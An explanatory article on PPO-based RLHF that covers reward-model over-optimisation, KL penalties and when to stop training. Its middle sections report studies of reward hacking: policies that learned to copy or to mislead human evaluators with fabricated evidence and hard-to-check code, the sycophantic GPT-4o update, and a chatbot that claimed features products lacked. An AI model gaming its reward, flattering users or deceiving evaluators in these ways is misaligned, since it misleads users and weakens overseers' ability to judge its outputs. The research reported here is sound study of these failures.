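# Over-optimisation and early stopping in PPO-based RLHF: why reward can rise while output quality falls

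## What does PPO-based RLHF optimise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model. The best-known early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step. When teams ran PPO for long enough, the score often kept rising while the responses got worse.

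RLHF became famous through ChatGPT and is now one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newer algorithms now compete with PPO, but researchers still use it as a baseline, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does on Pythia and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models.

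### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a useful example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the size of each dataset. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained GPT-3 model learned to imitate good responses written by contractors, on about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which PPO trains, and another stays frozen as the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions; here, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x.

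To produce the comparisons, labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt and a response. That number is the proxy reward, so called because it stands in for the human judgement that nobody has time to collect on every response. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

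P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Since only differences count, the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. A proxy reward of 3 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a 3 from another.

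The last dataset, used for PPO, contained about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so from this point on human preferences influence the policy only through the reward model.

### One PPO step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF applies the same method to text. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training involves four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value function (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*).

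1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used batches of 512 or 1,024.
2. The reward model scores each complete response. It gives nothing for half a response, and developers usually apply no discount for the delay.
3. The value function, a network that predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come, supplies a baseline. From it the algorithm estimates each token's advantage: how much better things went after that token than the baseline predicted.
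4. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage, lowers the probability of the others, and fits the value function to the rewards that actually arrived. Then a new batch begins.

The simplest advantage estimate is the reward from token t onwards minus the prediction V(s_t). If the value function predicted 1.0 and the response went on to earn 1.6, the advantage is +0.6. This is noisy, because each token takes credit or blame for everything that came after it. Most implementations therefore use generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-token surprise δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at that token, and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

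Â_t = δ_t + κδ_{t+1} + κ²δ_{t+2} + …

With κ = 1, this is the simple estimate again. With κ = 0, the estimate relies almost entirely on the value function, which reduces noise but introduces the value function's errors.

The update in the fourth step maximises the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

L(θ) = E_t [ min( ρ_t(θ) Â_t , clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, and E_t for the average over the tokens in the batch.
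- Â_t is the advantage estimate for token t.
- ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t) is the probability ratio: how likely the policy now makes token a_t after the text s_t, relative to π_old, the policy that sampled the batch. It starts at 1.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) leaves the ratio alone inside the interval and replaces it with the nearer end outside.
- ε sets the width of the interval. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with 0.2.

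Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the batch was sampled, and its advantage is +1. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases that token's term from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further, to 0.15, adds nothing, because the term is capped at 1.2. If the advantage is −1 instead, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. The cap is one-sided because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If the probability of a token with advantage −1 has risen to 0.15, its term is −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so lowering the probability still increases the objective.

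### KL divergence and the penalised reward

Developers rarely hand PPO the proxy reward alone. They also charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if the reference policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The divergence for that single choice is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree.

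The penalised reward subtracts the log-ratio of the sampled response from its score:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The KL coefficient λ, which most papers write as β, sets the price of distance. Ziegler and colleagues gave the term several purposes, among them keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A three-token response shows the arithmetic:

| Token | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Log-ratio (nats) |
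|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| lovely | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Whole response | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.79 |

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The policy is six times as likely as the reference policy to produce this response, which gives a log ratio of log 6, or 1.79. If the reward model scores the response 2.0 and λ is 0.1, the penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.18 = 1.82. About three-quarters of the penalty comes from "lovely" and the rest from "Paris". Implementations commonly apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the final token.

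A response's KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. Some papers report the total per response and others the average per token, so their figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. For example, a divergence of 10 nats over a 100-token response is 10/100 = 0.1 nats per token. Both figures describe the same policy, under which a typical sampled token is about 10% more probable than under the reference policy, and a typical whole response is about 22,000 times more probable. Comparisons between per-response figures also need to account for length. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or about 0.33 nats per token. Over a 400-token answer, the same 8 nats would be a much smaller change of 0.02 nats per token.

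Averaged over prompts and responses, the quantity that PPO-based RLHF maximises is

E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref).

PPO-based RLHF maximises a reward model's prediction of human preference, minus a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting model. Some developers add further terms. For example, the final InstructGPT models also trained on pretraining text during PPO to stop them getting worse at standard language tasks. No term in the objective measures what people think of the policy's current responses.

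### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how the policy changes. Clipping acts within one update and compares the policy with π_old, the policy before that update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as constraining how much the policy can change in a single update. After each update, π_old becomes the new policy, so the next update can move the policy further. The KL penalty compares the policy with π_ref, which stays fixed.

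Many small updates can therefore move the policy far from where it started. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled responses in batches of 1,024, which makes nearly 2,000 batches, each with its own π_old. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so it grows with the square of the number of steps if they all go in the same direction. A hundred such updates, each 0.001 nats from the one before, end up roughly 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats from the start. Real runs don't keep a constant direction, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty the divergence from the initial policy still grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. They ran most of their PPO experiments with λ = 0, which removes the penalty on total distance but keeps clipping. By their account, clipping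 still had an indirect effect, because a policy that changes slowly takes longer to move far from its starting point.

Even within one update, clipping is a soft limit. It limits the objective's incentive to change the probability ratio, but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). An update driven by other tokens can still push a token's ratio past 1.2.

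The original PPO paper adds to the confusion because it includes a different KL penalty. That penalty is on divergence from π_old, as an alternative to clipping, and it did somewhat worse than clipping on the robotics tasks. In RLHF, "the KL penalty" nearly always means the penalty on divergence from π_ref.

### Over-optimisation, overfitting and collapse

Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The definition requires one measure that training maximises and another that training doesn't use. Human judgement is the natural second measure, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of many runs, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its labels.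 The large model's score is the gold reward.

Stiennon and colleagues, who saw the effect with human labellers, wrote in a caption that optimisation against the reward model eventually "overfits". That word blurs the distinction between over-optimisation and ordinary overfitting. Ordinary overfitting is a gap between performance on the training data and performance on fresh data of the same kind, scored by the same measure, so held-out data are enough to expose it. The InstructGPT developers saw ordinary overfitting in two places. Their reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together, because each response then appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. Their supervised models overfitted on validation loss after one pass through the demonstrations, but the developers continued for 16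 passes because human ratings kept improving.

Testing a policy on fresh prompts is not enough to detect over-optimisation if the same reward model scores the responses. The policy can earn as high a proxy reward on these prompts as it did in training and still write worse responses than it did a thousand steps earlier.

A PPO run can also fail because its updates are too large. When Schulman and colleagues removed both clipping and the penalty, such updates ruined the policy, and the reward itself was very low. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average over seven simulated robotics tasks was −0.39, compared with 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. On one task, the policy finished well below a random policy.

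Papers don't always follow this distinction in their terminology. Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for a run that was over-optimised by the definition above. Its training loss converged smoothly and its reward rose, but neither human evaluators nor GPT-4 found the model's behaviour any better. The over-optimisation chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same kind of run, in which the gains don't appear in downstream evaluations but the reward curve looks healthy, so an engineer watching only that curve would have no reason to stop.

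## What do people see when they judge the outputs?

A team that doesn't trust its reward curve can ask people to compare the policy's responses at different levels of optimisation. In the best-known test, people saw the responses improve and then get much worse. In several other cases, judges liked outputs that were no better than before, or were worse.

### Labellers saw the summaries get worse

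Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless, they took an early 1.3-billion-parameter version and used PPO to train a series of policies against it, each with a different KL coefficient λ. A smaller λ allows stronger optimisation against the reward model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written, and the researchers plotted the actual win rate alongside the one the reward model predicted.

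Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the actual win rate fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that labellers tended to like the summaries from higher-scoring policies less. At that stage, picking the policy with the highest proxy reward would have been worse than picking one at random.

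The paper shows these win rates only in a plot, but it gives distances from the reference policy for three policies trained against the same reward model. With the penalty λ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, they ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away, so halving the penalty multiplied the distance by five. The researchers also published samples from the most heavily optimised policy, which was 250 nats away. That is about 5.2 nats per token over a 48-token summary, so a typical sampled token was around 180 times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

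The samples are clearly bad summaries. The policy summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and added that this was "negatively effecting" the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise". Most of the other samples follow the same template, whatever the post is about. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, a compromise has failed, there are three question marks, and the summary ends with a swear word and a plea for help ("pls halp"). The samples are also long, which fits the reward model's known bias towards length. However, Stiennon and colleagues point out that they still convey the rough gist of each post.

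This policy is an extreme case. The project's final models, trained with λ = 0.05 against a later reward model, were 14 and 18 nats from their reference policies, and labellers liked their summaries. They preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. PPO therefore improved summaries a lot before further optimisation made them worse. The points on the curve are separate runs with different penalties, not checkpoints of a single run, so the curve shows that too much optimisation makes summaries worse but doesn't directly show that too many training steps do. The experiments with gold rewards track quality during a run.

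Human preference can also fall when the optimisation target isn't a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised for ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They used best-of-n, sampling up to 2,048 summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. Its rankings matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of comparisons between samples from the supervised models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, for samples from the model trained on human feedback.

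The human judgements are noisy too. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement was lower for the better models. Two labellers gave the same verdict on 71% of pairs from the larger supervised model, but on only 60% of pairs from the larger PPO policy (standard error about 6 points). This much noise can't hide a collapse like the one at 250 nats, but it could easily hide the first small decline after the peak, which matters most for early stopping.

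### Labellers preferred copied sentences

Stiennon and colleagues took such care over their labellers because an earlier OpenAI project had gone wrong in its labelling. In that project, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They bought 60,000 labels from the contractor Scale AI and retrained the reward model as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

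This result worried the researchers, who found that the policy was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A baseline that returned the first three sentences of the text did even better. It beat the human-written summaries for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and it beat the trained policy 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

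The copying was selective, and Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". On Reddit, the policy began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay".

They gave two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Whenever the untrained model happened to copy a sentence, the result was usually true, and training reinforced it. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves, and the numbers support this:

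| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| PPO only (the copier) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Given these options, labellers had good reason to prefer the copier to the other models. Their strong preference for it over summaries written by people is harder to explain. The researchers' second explanation was that some labellers were relying on copying as a shortcut when judging summaries. It takes a few seconds to see that a sentence comes from the article, and much longer to check a paraphrase. On Reddit summaries, where labellers chose the best of four, they picked the same one as the researchers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and chance would give 25%. Labels were arriving continuously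 while the policy trained, so nobody noticed the habit in time.

The reward model here had learned what its labellers rewarded, and the policy produced it, so this was not over-optimisation in the sense of a reward model diverging from its labellers. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because a good result shows only that training has fitted their judgements. In the next project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their agreement with the researchers.

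### Approval rose and correctness didn't

Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to prove that a labeller has preferred the wrong one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks whose answers can be checked. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

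The researchers used PPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters in three set-ups. Two were for the questions: one used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The third was for programming, which had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot. The evaluators had used an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned its reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests.

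Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions and 250 programming problems, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers to the questions, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs; they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

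| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last row covers only the items that both models got wrong, so it compares the models on the same items. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

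After PPO, evaluators spent as long as before on questions (the full three minutes) and slightly longer on programs (558 seconds against 540), but the outputs had become harder to judge. Both models made up evidence when answering questions, but the trained model's fabrications, such as statistics, were more plausible, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own three to five tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, evaluators caught the error in the initial model's program, which passed 58% of the official tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 27%.

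Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the released code cut each story to at most 482 tokens when training on the questions. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. A policy trained under these conditions has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. In the replication, each trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

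Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward rose with it. When they restored the truncation and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as it had in their replication of the original experiment. So the missing text accounts for most of the lost learning, but the older model or the prompting must have contributed to the decline.

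Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said truncation is common in popular training frameworks, and that a reward model without the passage mimics a person who has no time to check a long text. This fairly describes some pipelines, but the original paper doesn't mention either choice and presents the set-up as standard practice.

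Nobody has repeated the human part of the study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers after PPO still stands. But the size of the effect on the question-answering task is weak evidence about pipelines in which the policy and the reward model can read the text they are working with. The programming result is probably more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions lost text there too, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues compared outputs only from before and after training, so their study can't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better.

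### Users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive actions.

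According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the tests before launch looked good. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, though, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the evaluation and A/B results over the expert testers' impressions, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

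Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also used ratings of this kind as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If users reward agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test based on those ratings, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

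After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

It isn't clear how closely this case resembles over-optimisation in PPO. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, but didn't name the algorithm or publish any training curves. Its account suggests that the fault came from the mix of rewards rather than the length of the run, and an earlier checkpoint trained on the same mix might have had a milder form of the same fault. The case is most useful as evidence about judges, because users of a real product gave good marks to a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

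### Ratings changed when people learned the outcome

In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested how much the timing of feedback matters. They gave 200 participants a shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot that could. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next found out whether the item met the requirement and could return it. Everyone, including those who hadn't bought anything, gave a second rating.

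Half the participants in each scenario used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a larger language model playing the customer gave the training ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
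| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. The two chatbots scored nearly the same on the first rating, but the one trained on immediate ratings did far worse on every other measure because it told customers about features the products lacked. Its first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers had actually done.

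The chatbots in this human study were trained with direct preference optimisation, not PPO, so they learned from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The study also compares two trained models with each other but not with the model they started from, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings made things worse for real customers. Liang and colleagues' evidence for that comes only from simulated customers. In a PPO run with Llama 2, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. This resembles the over-optimisation curve, except that the rising measure is the judge's own rating.

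### Approval and correctness can come apart

Wen and colleagues distinguish the reward used in training, the approval of a person with limited time, and correctness, which are often all called "quality". The summaries at 250 nats had a high reward but low approval. Labellers could see their flaws, so a team that regularly compared checkpoints by hand would have known to stop training. The incorrect programs and the chatbot's false claims had both a high reward and high approval, so a team relying on the same comparisons would have kept training.

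Collecting more judgements of the same kind helps only with noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But a majority vote doesn't correct errors that come from a shortcut most labellers share, such as trusting copied sentences or programs that pass a few easy tests. Finding those errors requires a different check, such as an answer key, a full set of unit tests, a judge with more time, or the eventual outcome. A gold reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons reproduces the labellers' errors, so a rising gold reward is evidence that people would approve of the outputs, but not necessarily that the outputs are correct.

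## When does quality peak, and can the peak be predicted?

Gold rewards make it practical to track quality throughout a run. Gao and colleagues found that these rewards rise and fall along a smooth curve with only two constants, which determine where the peak is. But the constants are hard to find before the run has passed the peak.

### An experiment without labellers

Gao and colleagues followed the InstructGPT pipeline but took the preferences from a model:

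1. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT served as the gold model.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers kept back 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. PPO trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs. The gold model scored the policy's responses along the way.

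The researchers set the gold scale so that the reference policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above that average.

As PPO moved the policy away from the reference policy, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. These curves average over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave very differently. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers used best-of-n sampling with a small proxy to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the winning answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. A team that tracks only a handful of prompts could easily misjudge where quality peaks.

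### The curve for PPO

Because KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy by its square root, d = √KL. If R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, these formulas fit their results:

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The constant α mostly sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the returns shrink and turn negative. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

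At the peak of the PPO curve, the slope is zero:

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At this distance, α − β ln d* equals β, so the height of the peak is R* = βd*. The gain falls to zero when ln d reaches α/β, at e times the peak distance. The KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever α and β are.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, which don't come from the paper, the peak is at d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gain there is 0.4 × 4.5, or about 1.8 standard deviations. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model that training started from.

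For best-of-n, the same steps put the peak at d* = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula on data they had not seen when they chose it. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated the PPO formula from the early part of each curve to the rest, but they had chosen that formula after seeing whole curves. The PPO formula also has a known flaw, which is that its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removes the flaw but made the extrapolations substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

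The PPO formula also fits some methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied it to three such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The PPO formula is therefore best treated as a convenient description of the curve, since other formulas may fit the same data and can give different estimates of how steeply quality falls.

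### The cost of stopping early or late

A team can work out the cost of missing the peak without knowing α or β. Let x = d/d*, the distance as a fraction of the peak distance. Substituting d = xd* into the PPO formula turns the bracket into β(1 − ln x), and dividing by R* = βd* leaves

R/R* = x(1 − ln x).

| Distance d relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | KL divergence in the example | Share of the peak gain |
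|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.3 nats | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 nats | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 11 nats | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 nats | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 45 nats | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 80 nats | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 148 nats | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | 181 nats | −30% |

Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the first column is also a rough guide to training time. A run that stops at half the peak distance gets 85% of the peak gain, and one that continues to twice the peak distance ends with 61%.

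The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping 20% short of the peak distance or 20% past it loses only about 2% of the gain. Overshooting by half the peak distance loses slightly less than stopping short by the same amount (11% against 15%). But a team that doesn't know where the peak is will often be wrong by a factor of two or more, and then stopping late is much worse. Stopping early can lose at most the whole gain, while the loss from stopping late has no limit.

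The table's figures are least reliable for very short runs, because the formula is wrong near zero. Past the peak, quality could fall more steeply than the table shows. If the best-of-n shape applied to PPO, the share would be x(2 − x), and a run that went to twice the peak distance would lose all of its quality gain.

Because the curve is flat near its peak, errors in the constants also matter less. In the example, changing β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41, and changing it to 0.45 moves the peak to about 12. An error of about 12% in β shifts the peak by a factor of nearly two, but a team that stopped at 20 nats would keep about 95% of the available gain in either case.

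### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimisation before quality peaks. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons the same. A single α fit all the PPO curves, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest fall in β moves the peak much further out and makes it higher.

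More comparisons also helped, though α and β followed no such clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. A reward model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss on held-out pairs only to 0.686. Repeating those comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, while one pass over 8,000 gave a loss of 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons before they learned much, although the researchers noted that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

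Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tried. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a much larger effect in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges, and tracked quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, quality peaked at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded period of about 460 steps. When the judge gave its verdict directly, the largest policy kept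 improving until about step 450.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Raychev and colleagues used an online version of direct preference optimisation, not PPO, and compared the number of steps at the peak, while Gao and colleagues compared KL divergence. But the results are a good reason not to reuse a step count that worked for a small policy on a larger one.

Output quality has also risen and then fallen in PPO runs outside OpenAI. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used open models: a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty (λ = 0.0001), using eight random seeds. In the first round, before they retrained the reward model on new data, the gold score dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence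 of about 200 nats and became negative.

### Why the same KL divergence means different things for PPO and best-of-n

It would be convenient to find the peak with best-of-n, which needs no training, and then stop PPO at the same KL divergence. This doesn't work, because PPO uses far more KL divergence to get the same improvement. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the reference policy has already written, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n:

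KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

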